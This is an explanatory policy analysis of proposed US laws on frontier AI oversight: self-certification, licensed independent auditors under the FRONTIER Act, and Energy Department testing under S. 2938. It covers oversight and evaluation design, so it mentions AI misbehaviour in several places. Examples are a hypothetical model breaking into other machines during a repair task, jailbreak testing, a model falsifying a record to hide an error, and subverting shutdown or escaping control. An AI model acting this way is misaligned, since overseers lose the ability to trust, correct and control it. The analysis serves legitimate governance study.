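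Self-certification lets carmakers introduce new models without waiting for agency approval, and NHTSA can concentrate on spot checks. It buys cars from dealers and has laboratories test them. In the frontal crash test, a car carrying belted dummies hits a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles per hour while sensors measure the forces on the dummies. Another laboratory can repeat the test. Deaths per mile driven in the United States have fallen by about three quarters since 1966, although better roads, seat-belt laws and emergency medicine also contributed.

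A certificate covers only what the standards test. In 2014, General Motors recalled about 2.6 million certified cars because their ignition switches could slip out of position, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. Some of its engineers had known about problems with the switch for about a decade, and the company's compensation fund eventually linked 124 deaths to it.

Deployers under S. 3312 would have depended on AI developers' documentation much as carmakers depended on test data from Takata, a Japanese airbag supplier. Takata's inflators could explode after years of heat and humidity, and in 2017 the company pleaded guilty to fraud for giving carmakers false test data.

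NHTSA can order a recall for a safety defect even when a car meets every standard, whereas under S. 3312 the commerce secretary could act only against violations. The bill also did not create a program for buying and testing AI systems. An AI system can change with every update, so a certificate may soon describe a version that is no longer in use.

Government approval also has weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute noted that the United States does not rely on self-certification for airplanes. But the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies them, delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' employees. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, House investigators faulted that arrangement.

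### Committee approval and expiry

The Senate Commerce Committee approved its version of the bill on July 31, 2024, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023). The committee changed the certification clause's heading from "Self-certification of compliance" to "Certification of compliance". Its version would also have required the Commerce Department to plan a way to determine whether systems met the standards, which might have led to outside checks. In a release the same day, Sen. John Thune's office (2024) still said companies would self-certify under the bill.

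Cantwell, the committee's chair, reported the bill to the full Senate on December 18, 2024. By then it had eight sponsors, four from each party. It expired about two weeks later without a floor vote, just as Thune became majority leader.

None of the main testing bills of 2025 and 2026 adopted certification by deployers. The FRONTIER Act's audits come closest to S. 3312's risk assessment, but a licensed auditor would carry them out instead of the company.

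## Licensed private auditors under the FRONTIER Act and similar drafts

In 2026 Obernolte and Trahan proposed that the largest developers have their safety work judged by private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department, instead of judging it themselves. They call these auditors independent verification organizations (IVOs).

### From the June draft to the July bill

The Great American AI Act, their June discussion draft, covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Each would have had to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it decides whether a model is dangerous and what it does about the danger. A licensed IVO would then have checked whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. CAISI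 would have issued the licenses and received the reports.

This role would have been new for CAISI, which had tested models only by agreement. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls it "quasi-regulatory" and notes that the draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST.

DLA Piper traces much of the draft to laws in California and New York. Among the states, only Illinois had passed a bill requiring outside audits, and its governor had not yet signed it. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes the draft as a dramatic expansion of the Illinois idea. Virginia had also passed a law on independent verification organizations (IVOs), though it imposed no requirements. The draft's audit section would have expired after three years.

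The July 22 text of the FRONTIER Act sets no expiry date for its audits and moves the licensing to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. It also assigns the two checks to different auditors. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, had concerns about the June draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Purser praised the new bill's "strong auditing provisions" but asked for further changes.

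### What each size of developer would owe

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies that train frontier models by size. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A "very large" developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. Very large developers must meet every requirement in this table, including those for large developers.

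| Duty | Who owes it | When it starts | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on the model | All frontier developers | At or before deployment | Each new or substantially modified model |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large and very large | One year after enactment | Review every year |
| Hire an auditor to check compliance with the framework | Large and very large | One year after enactment | Every year |
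| Hire an IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Very large only | One year after Commerce licenses the first IVO able to take a client | Report at least every six months |

The framework must cover all of the company's frontier models. It must explain what level of capability the company treats as potentially catastrophic, how the company assesses models against that level, and how it uses the results to decide on release and internal use. It must also cover how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. The under secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements.

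A company has to comply with its own framework or risk fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. If a framework requires two separate cyberattack evaluations before every release, for example, the annual auditor would look for records of both. If the company ran only one before a release, the auditor would report the deviation, the company's explanation and a recommendation. Within 30 days, the company would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

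This auditor does not need a license. It must have demonstrated competence and experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. It may read unredacted material, but the developer can require it to work on site and restrict its note-taking.

A company that promises less in its framework has fewer commitments to violate. If a large developer's framework meets the federal minimum, the compliance auditor has no duty to assess whether the company should have promised more. An IVO would assess that only for very large developers.

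### How a firm becomes an IVO

An applicant would send the under secretary a plan listing the benchmarks and methods it would use, how it would recommend fixes and check on them, and how it would keep its methods current. It would also have to list its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors. Expert panels on particular risks could advise on the decision.

The under secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models the firm assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. Taken literally, the second requirement would disqualify every applicant, because an auditor can report a weak safeguard but cannot repair it.

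Once licensed, an IVO would get timely access to a developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. The developer could impose only security rules narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, a tighter limit than the one for compliance audits. The IVO would have to describe in its report any material restriction on its access.

The under secretary would have to revoke the license of an IVO that loses its independence, departs materially from its plan, or keeps using methods that new technology has made obsolete. An IVO would also lose its license if a model it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless it could show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. This exception would give IVOs a reason to document the problems they find.

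The other consequences are mild. The bill forbids an IVO to knowingly misrepresent its findings but sets no fine, although other federal laws on false statements might apply. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. If a model the IVO had approved carried out a cyberattack that cost hospitals $3 billion but injured no one, the hospitals could not sue the IVO. Without some protection, one disaster could bankrupt an audit firm, and few firms might enter the business.

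### A review of procedures, not a test of the model

The FRONTIER Act requires an assessment, which it defines as "a review" of whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. It does not directly require anyone outside the company to test a model.

The bill requires testing only indirectly. A framework must describe how the company assesses each model for dangerous capabilities, which in practice means running evaluations, and how it uses a third party to assess the risk of crossing its thresholds. An IVO could also run its own tests, since it has access to the developer's systems. The bill lets the under secretary decide whether to include hands-on tests in the minimum requirements for assessments.

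The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the July bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), but wants it to go further. One of ARI's principles for a federal framework is an assurance mechanism that "ensures specific systems are safe" in addition to auditing a lab's general practices. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), defends the bill's design because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would be hard to change.

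A developer can release a model without waiting for an IVO's verdict. It must publish its report on the model, including the results of its own risk assessments, before or at the time of deployment, and a large developer must also have a current registration with the Commerce Department. Neither requirement involves an outside judgment that the model is safe. For example, a developer could release one model in January and another in April, and the IVO might not report on either until June.

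### When an IVO finds a deficiency

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model on April 1. On March 1 its IVO sends a report to the company and the under secretary. The company tests whether its models can help with biological weapons before fine-tuning them but not after. The IVO calls this a material weakness and recommends repeating the tests on the finished model.

By March 15 the company must tell the IVO what it will do, and it replies that it will repeat the tests in June. The IVO has a week to respond, and on March 22 it gives the opinion that June is too late. By March 31 the company must send the Commerce Department a report that includes this opinion, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original findings. The public would learn of the weakness but not necessarily of the IVO's opinion, because the bill does not require anyone to publish it.

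On April 1 the company can release the model. The bill requires it to respond to the recommendation, and sets fines for failing to respond or misrepresenting its response, but does not expressly require it to follow the recommendation. The under secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". That phrase might provide a basis for ordering the developer to act, but it appears among the rules for IVOs and may apply only to them.

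If the company's own framework promised tests on the finished model, releasing it without them would be a violation, and the attorney general could seek fines and an injunction. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time. If the IVO determined that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could issue an emergency order.

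If new information between reports showed that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, the IVO would have to file a supplemental report within seven days, and the company would then have seven days to respond.

### Can an auditor weigh benefits against catastrophe?

IVOs would judge companies against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. It gives no formula, but the simplest reading is that expected benefits must exceed the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would cause.

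Suppose a developer expects a model to produce $20 billion in benefits in its first year, and the IVO estimates a 1 percent chance that the model will help someone release a pathogen that kills 10,000 people during that year. At $13 million a life, roughly the value federal agencies use to weigh safety rules, the deaths would amount to $130 billion. One percent of that is $1.3 billion, far less than the expected benefits, so the model passes. It would still pass if the probability were 15 percent, because the expected loss would be $19.5 billion, though few people would consider that chance of 10,000 deaths acceptable.

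The result also depends on which benefits count. If the company already sells a model almost as good, the new one may add only $1 billion in value, and the same 1 percent risk would then fail the test. The bill does not specify whether to count total or added benefits, over what period, or whether to include the developer's profits.

Suppose a $10 million safeguard would cut the probability from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, saving 50 lives on average. If the IVO counts the full $20 billion in benefits, the model already meets the standard, so the IVO has no reason under the definition to insist on the safeguard. A model with larger benefits can therefore pose more danger and still meet the standard.

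The probability is the least reliable number in the calculation. The Food and Drug Administration also weighs benefits against risks, but it has data from clinical trials. No one has a record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a rate. One IVO might estimate 0.1 percent and another 20 percent, and at 20 percent the model fails even if the full $20 billion in benefits is counted.

An IVO would probably avoid the arithmetic and give a professional judgment instead, after checking that the company's danger thresholds leave a margin, that its safeguards hold up against a skilled red team and that managers act on bad results. An auditor can do that work, but its conclusion would depend on how much risk it thinks tolerable rather than on a calculation that another auditor could repeat. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for setting "one public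 standard" while letting verifiers compete on methods. Because the standard is so open, the result could depend on which methods a verifier uses. The under secretary could narrow the differences by fixing the time period, the baseline and the minimum tests when approving IVO plans.

### Auditors in the later proposals

Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. According to a Politico report relayed by Lau and colleagues, the new version would add audit and disclosure duties for companies whose AI systems do much of the work of building the next models, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The July text already requires IVOs to assess risks from a company's internal use of its models, which would include this work, but has no rules specific to it. The full text of the new version was still unpublished on November 29, according to Broadband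 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

On November 19, Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released the outline of their SAFE AI Act, which is unrelated to Warner's bill of the same name. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and provide for civil penalties and emergency powers. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says companies should show they have done their homework before wide use and that the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work." She does not mention licensing the outside reviewers or blocking a release if they object. The sponsors are still taking comments on the text.

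Politico reported on October 16 that Anthropic has its own draft bill. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine both developers and their frontier models, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft would require developers to test their models and have them independently evaluated. Its evaluators would examine the models themselves, while the FRONTIER Act's auditors need only review procedures. But registering is usually easier than getting a license, which requires an applicant to prove its independence and the quality of its methods.

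The reporting duty in Anthropic's proposal is also narrower than the FRONTIER Act's. Evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an "imminent enumerated risk", while the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours start when an IVO concludes that the danger exists. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could act only on risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and only by asking a federal judge. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

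Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the proposal could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

### Who pays the auditor

Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for annual compliance auditors, and also bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other. The act has no such clause for IVOs, whose judgments matter more, but the under secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs and make them report their funding sources.

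A very large developer has to "retain" its IVO, so the developer would presumably pay it. A rule against tying payment to the result does not remove the pressure on the IVO to reach a favorable one, because the developer can hire a different IVO the next year. Few companies are big enough to need an IVO, so losing one client could cost an IVO a large share of its income.

Financial auditing has long had this problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and requiring the lead partners on an audit to rotate. The FRONTIER Act contains neither rule, though the under secretary could add both.

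Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that it lacks "truly independent verification" and contemporaneous records. The bill would require IVOs and developers to keep each report and its supporting materials for at least five years, but it does not require developers to record safety decisions as they make them. An IVO could therefore find only a later account of why the company went ahead.

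Supporters rely on the license as a safeguard, and Fathom points out that the government can revoke it when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". But the under secretary may not learn of poor work until after an accident, and revoking a license would be difficult if only two or three IVOs existed. Competition can also reward leniency. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an article about the voluntary White House accord on AI safety that companies signed in September, an auditor argues that a credible market protects careful auditors "from being undercut" by careless ones.

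Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, doubts that better auditors would be enough. She said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The April 1 release in the example above supports her view.

### Who could do the work

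Many of the people best able to judge frontier models work at the companies that build them, or used to work there and still own shares. Strict independence rules would exclude some of them, but loose rules would make the license less credible. Gottheimer's point about security clearances, which MeriTalk reported, also applies to IVOs. The FRONTIER Act does not provide for clearing their staff, who might need classified information to judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons was accurate.

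The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations rely on methodologies "that do not yet exist". The warning concerns a different proposal, a policy blueprint from OpenAI, but an IVO applicant would also need such methods and would have to submit them before examining its first company.

Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs could subcontract specialized work, such as biological testing, while remaining responsible for it. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence. FAI lists expertise and greater capacity among the design's advantages. A legal duty to hire auditors would also draw new firms into the field.

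Very large developers would have no duties under the IVO section until the under secretary licensed a firm with room for a client, which might take years. But a single firm with room for one client would start a one-year deadline for all of them. After that year, any company that had not found an IVO would face fines of up to $1 million a day, even if every licensed firm was full.

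## The Department of Energy testing program in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025, would have the federal government test models itself, whereas the FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors. The bill would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Every developer above the bill's compute threshold would have to take part.

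The program's stated purpose is to give Congress test data on which to base permanent rules. It would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

### What a developer would have to hand over

Section 4 requires each covered developer to "participate in the program" and to give the energy secretary, on request, whatever the secretary needs to carry it out. The bill's examples include code, training data, weights, details of the model's training and architecture (how its internal parts fit together), and the "interface engine". That term may be a slip for "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model. The secretary could also request things not listed.

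Testers with this material could learn much more about a model than a customer can by prompting it. With the weights, they could fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and see what someone who stole the weights could make it do. With the training data, they could check whether the developer had filtered out dangerous biology papers and whether the data included the test questions.

The developer owes these materials only if the secretary asks for them, so a secretary who opposed AI regulation could request almost nothing and developers would still be in compliance. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, omits this condition when it describes the bill as requiring disclosure of essentially all information about a system before deployment.

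A company becomes a covered developer as soon as it takes steps to start a training run above the threshold, which is 10^26 operations unless Congress approves a new definition. A company that substantially modifies someone else's frontier model also counts, though the bill doesn't define a substantial modification. Deployment means giving anyone outside the developer access to the model, including by publishing its weights.

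### What the department would do with the model

The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the program, which must "offer standardized and classified testing". Standardized tests would let officials compare models from different companies. Classified tests could draw on secret weapons information, and developers would find it harder to train their models on the questions.

The tests must measure how likely a model is to cause what the bill calls an adverse AI incident. In a hypothetical test, the department puts a model in a simulated company network and tells it to repair one server. Testers run the exercise 1,000 times and find that the model breaks into other machines in 30 of them, a rate of 3 percent. They then repeat the exercise with jailbreaks, because the bill requires testing that matches or exceeds the jailbreaking techniques the department expects outside the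 laboratory. The second rate might be much higher. The probability of a real-world incident also depends on how many people use the model and what they ask it to do, so neither rate measures it directly.

Where feasible, the program would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties and "blind model evaluations", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It could mean that graders judge a model's answers without knowing which company built it, which would help prevent bias if a grader had once worked for one of the developers.

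After testing, the developer would receive a formal report identifying the risks and safety measures the department evaluated. The program would also recommend emergency plans and ways to contain a dangerous model. If the report were classified, only employees with security clearances could read it, and the bill does not provide a way for employees to obtain them.

### Release depends on taking part, not on the results

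Section 4(b) bars anyone from deploying a covered model unless that person "is in compliance with subsection (a)". Subsection (a) requires developers only to participate in the program and supply materials. The bill doesn't set a passing score or give the secretary the power to approve or reject a model. A developer that cooperated fully could therefore still release a model after receiving an alarming report.

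Several press accounts describe the bill as stricter than it is. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the bill would prohibit deployment until a model "meets the bill's required safety criteria", and that the fine would apply to each day a model operates "without government clearance". The bill contains neither safety criteria nor a clearance procedure. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* says a developer would have to show that its product complies with the program, but the bill requires the developer to comply, not its product. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* is more accurate but still slightly overstates the bill when it describes developers submitting models for testing before they reach the market. The bill doesn't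 require the department to finish, or even start, testing a model before its release.

The bill does not define "participate", but its other provisions would make it hard for the department to argue that a developer has not participated until the tests are over, or until it has adopted the recommended safeguards. The program only has to "offer" testing, and it only recommends safeguards. The secretary must also advise Congress on whether to create certification and licensing requirements, which would make little sense if the bill already imposed them.

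The power to request information gives the secretary more practical leverage, because a developer that has not answered a request is out of compliance and cannot deploy. The department could delay a model it considered dangerous by sending one request after another, though a court might ask whether each request was "necessary to carry out the program", as the bill requires.

A passing score set now would be based on little data. If testers find that a model gives useful help with 15 percent of the hard steps in making a pathogen, it isn't obvious whether Congress should block the release. Seven years of results might make that easier to judge. Without a passing score, a bad result would not delay a model's release, so developers would have less reason to make the model look harmless in testing, although they might still worry that the results would lead to stricter laws.

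But if the tests found a serious danger, the government, unlike under Romney's bill, would have no power to stop the release. It could only warn hospitals or power companies and try to persuade the developer to wait.

### From the start of training to release

Suppose Congress passed the same text again and it became law on March 1, 2027. The table follows a developer that complies.

| Date | Event | Effect under the bill |
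|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | The bill becomes law | Section 4 applies immediately |
| May 30, 2027 | 90 days after enactment | The Energy Department must have set up the program |
| June 14, 2027 | The developer starts a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations | It is a covered developer and must take part |
| October 1, 2027 | The secretary asks for weights and code by October 31 | The developer must supply them |
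| October 25, 2027 | The developer hands them over | It is in compliance |
| November 22, 2027 | The department reports that jailbreaks obtained help with a nerve agent in 40 of 100 attempts | The developer has no duty to fix the problem |
| December 1, 2027 | The developer releases the model | The release is legal |
| February 24, 2028 | 360 days after enactment | The secretary's plan for permanent oversight is due in Congress |
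| March 1, 2034 | Seven years after enactment | The program ends unless Congress has renewed it |

The plan is due nearly three months after the release. It is the only document in which the secretary must analyze test results for Congress. Officials could warn members sooner, but the bill wouldn't require them to.

If the developer refuses to hand over the weights by October 31 and then hands them over on January 30, it will have been in violation for 90 days, from November 1 through January 29. The bill sets a fine of "not less than $1,000,000 per day", so the developer would owe at least $90 million. It would owe this even if it had not released the model, because refusing the request is itself a violation.

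If the developer also released the model on December 1, it would have broken the ban on deployment for 60 of those days. The bill doesn't specify whether the two violations add up. If they do, the minimum fine rises to $150 million. The bill sets no maximum, so a court could impose a much larger fine. But a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day, and the minimum daily fine for one violation is less than 4 percent of that.

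The bill doesn't name the official who would seek the daily fine or specify whether the penalty is civil or criminal. It also doesn't expressly let a court order a model taken offline. These omissions matter most for a company that publishes its model's weights without taking part in the testing program. The company could not recall copies that others had downloaded, and it is unclear whether the fine would stop once it cooperated.

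The start and end dates also create legal problems. Developers could not take part in the program between March 1 and its opening, so a literal reading would forbid every covered release for up to three months. The ban on deployment has no expiry date, so after 2034 it would require participation in a program that no longer existed. A court would probably avoid both results, but a company that relied on this would be taking a risk.

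### Incidents, loss of control and scheming

An adverse AI incident can involve a loss-of-control scenario, a risk that an adversary will turn an AI system into a weapon, a threat to critical infrastructure, scheming, or "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". An attempt at any of these also counts. Labor market effects are hard to test in a laboratory. The department could measure how well a model does an accountant's work, but it could not observe how many accountants would lose their jobs.

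The definition of loss of control has seven alternatives, and a system needs to meet only one. Some describe situations that worry AI safety researchers, such as a system subverting attempts to shut it down. Others are much broader, covering any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming" or deviates from rules that its operators set. Only the last alternative, for unpredictable behavior, requires harm to humanity.

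Suppose a hotel uses a frontier model to handle bookings and tells it never to offer a discount above 10 percent, but the model misreads a coupon and gives a guest 15 percent off. Because the model behaved contrary to its instruction, this is a loss-of-control scenario and therefore an adverse AI incident, even though the hotel lost only a few dollars. If conventional booking software made the same mistake because a programmer typed 15 instead of 10, the error would fall outside the definition because the software isn't an AI system.

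The bill defines scheming as behavior to deceive designers or operators, for example by hiding a system's true capabilities, so the coupon error is not scheming. Suppose the manager then asks the model to list its discounts and it records 10 percent for that guest. That would be scheming if the model changed the number to conceal its mistake, but not if it copied the wrong line. The record could look identical in both cases, and the bill gives no method for telling them apart. Testers could repeat the exercise many times and see whether false entries appear mostly when the model has an error to hide.

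No penalty depends on the number of incidents, so these broad definitions would not keep any model off the market, but they could make the data less useful. Every frontier model sometimes ignores an instruction, so a count that included every such case would show that all of them are almost certain to cause adverse incidents. The department could solve this by grading incidents by severity, although the bill doesn't require it. If a later Congress required models to be free of adverse incidents before release and didn't narrow the definitions, probably no general-purpose model could qualify.

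### The plan for Congress and the nationalization clause

The secretary's plan must summarize test results on scheming, weapons, self-replication and AI systems that automate AI development. It must also recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and a structure for federal oversight. Finally, it must propose automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, which could help officials detect large unreported training runs.

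The plan is due within 270 days after the deadline for starting the program. The department might test only a handful of models in that time, so the first plan would probably rest on little data. The bill requires updates at least once a year, and these might be more useful.

The program must also prepare options for "preventing or managing" artificial superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, including "potential nationalization", in which the government would take over AI companies or their systems. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can, or could easily be modified to, operate autonomously for long stretches, match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control.

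The clause requires officials to describe how a government takeover of a company might work, alongside other options. It doesn't authorize the Energy Department to carry one out, and Congress could ignore the result. The MIRI post praises the clause as a sign that the sponsors take superintelligence seriously. Critics of nationalization object to the government studying it at all.

### What the bill leaves out

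The bill provides no money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted shortly after its introduction. This is a serious gap for a program that would need red teams, secure computers and enough chips to run several frontier models. The secretary could recommend more funding in the first plan, but the department would have to pay for the tests in that plan from its existing budget.

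The department has no deadline for completing a test. A developer that has supplied everything requested can release its model without waiting for the results, so the government could learn of a danger after millions of people had used the model.

The bill also lacks rules for protecting what developers hand over. It sets no security standard for storing weights and doesn't limit which other agencies may see them, whereas S. 4178, one of the 2024 institute bills, had detailed confidentiality provisions. Existing federal law exempts trade secrets from public-records requests and makes it a crime for officials to disclose them without authority. The criminal penalty deters leaks by officials but does little against foreign hackers. Taking a company's secrets also raises the constitutional question of whether the government must compensate the company.

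A developer that considered a request excessive could not appeal within the department. It could probably sue under the general law on agency decisions, but it might face the daily fine during the case.

Internal use is a more complicated gap. A company could use a new model to write its software or train its next model without deploying it, since no outsider would have access. MIRI's post criticizes the bill for not requiring disclosure before a company begins training a model or uses it internally. The secretary would still have some power, because the duty to supply information applies from the start of a training run. But the secretary would first have to know that the model existed, and the bill doesn't require companies to announce training runs. A company could also argue that it had not built an internal model "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which is part of the definition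 of a covered developer.

The bill defines adverse incidents but does not require developers to report them, so the department might not hear from the developer if a released model began breaking into computers.

### Support and objections

The MIRI post calls the bill "an exciting step" with "a handful of small issues". It values the bill as a precedent for mandatory evaluation and for imposing even small costs on AI development. Besides noting the gap on internal use, the post says the secretary's plan should cover how the United States could be sure that nobody abroad was building superintelligence, probably through international agreements. It concedes that the bill would not by itself prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

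ARI also supported the bill. Its president, Brad Carson, called it "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails" (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). A year later, in a coalition letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations called for binding safety standards set by the government and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. S. 2938 would make evaluation mandatory, but it sets no safety standards and doesn't cover internal deployment, so passing it unchanged would not meet all of the letter's requests.

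The most detailed criticism of the program concerns a copy of it that Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, put into a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages in March 2026. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes the same Energy Department program, duty to participate and bar on deployment. The Foundation for American Innovation attacked these provisions in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), and its objections to the testing program apply equally to S. 2938.

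FAI argues that the program would duplicate CAISI with no new funding, and that a mandate would upset the "healthy equilibrium" of voluntary testing by CAISI. Its strongest argument is that the program would increase the risk of theft. Model weights can represent billions of dollars of research in a file small enough for a thumb drive, and each additional copy gives hackers another target. FAI counts 159 successful intrusions into the Energy Department between 2010 and 2014. It also cites Russian intelligence reaching the department's business networks in 2020 and foreign hackers breaching a plant that makes nuclear weapons parts in 2025.

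The department's security record is worrying, but it doesn't show that the program would necessarily expose the weights. The 2020 breach reached business networks, and the department could keep weights on isolated classified computers or test them at the developer's site. S. 2938 would allow both arrangements without requiring either. An amendment forbidding the department to copy weights onto any internet-connected network would address much of the objection.

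Chemical Facility Security News acknowledges that the bill gives the department no real regulatory power over developers, but argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines amounts to "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. That outcome is not certain, since Congress would have to pass another law or renew the program. But the bill does ask the secretary to recommend regulation, so it is fair to suggest that it might lead there.

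### From the 2023 licensing framework to the bill

On September 8, 2023, two years before S. 2938, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley released a more ambitious framework for AI legislation. Blumenthal then chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology, and Hawley was its senior Republican. According to the text from Blumenthal's office, an independent oversight body would have licensed companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition.

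Licensed companies would have had to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body could have audited applicants and would have run a public database of models and failures. Even this framework set no score that a model had to reach. But the body could have stopped a company by refusing it a license, whereas the Energy Department would have no way to stop one under S. 2938.

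Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of 2023. S. 2938 made licensing one of the subjects for the energy secretary's recommendations. It replaced the framework's independent body with the Department of Energy, and the public database with classified tests and reports to Congress. But the government would do the testing, which the framework had left to companies.

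The framework also called for letting people sue AI companies for harm. Hawley pursued that idea in separate bills, including one with Sen. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, that would treat AI systems as products under liability law.

### Action since introduction

The Senate sent S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and no committee vote followed. Hawley doesn't sit on that committee. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a page on a bill-tracking site, lists two cosponsors, one from Connecticut and one a Republican from Tennessee.

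The bill got new attention in September 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems and employees of leading developers went public with warnings. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted past the election, and Trump publicly dismissed the warnings of an AI takeover as a hoax.

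Two weeks later, at a Senate hearing on September 30, Hawley argued that companies should pay for damage their AI agents cause and should not write their own regulations, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He and Sen. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Under that bill, developers could face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. It would punish careless developers after an attack, whereas S. 2938 would test for hacking ability before release.

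## The Commerce review office in the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616), which Senators Romney, Reed, Moran, King and Hassan introduced, would have let the Commerce Department block the release of a model found to be dangerous. The government would have written the test and developers would have run it themselves, an arrangement the sponsors called a "take-home test" in an announcement published by Hassan's office. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, introduced nine months later, would let a developer release a model even after federal testers had found it dangerous.

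### An office limited to five risks

S. 5616 would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. A Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience would have led the office. Eight agencies, including the NSA and the Energy Department, would each have lent it at least one employee for a year or more.

The under secretary could also have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules on pay and dismissal, which would have helped the office compete with AI companies for staff. The bill authorized $50 million, five times the maximum CAISI could receive for fiscal 2026, but did not specify how many years the money had to last.

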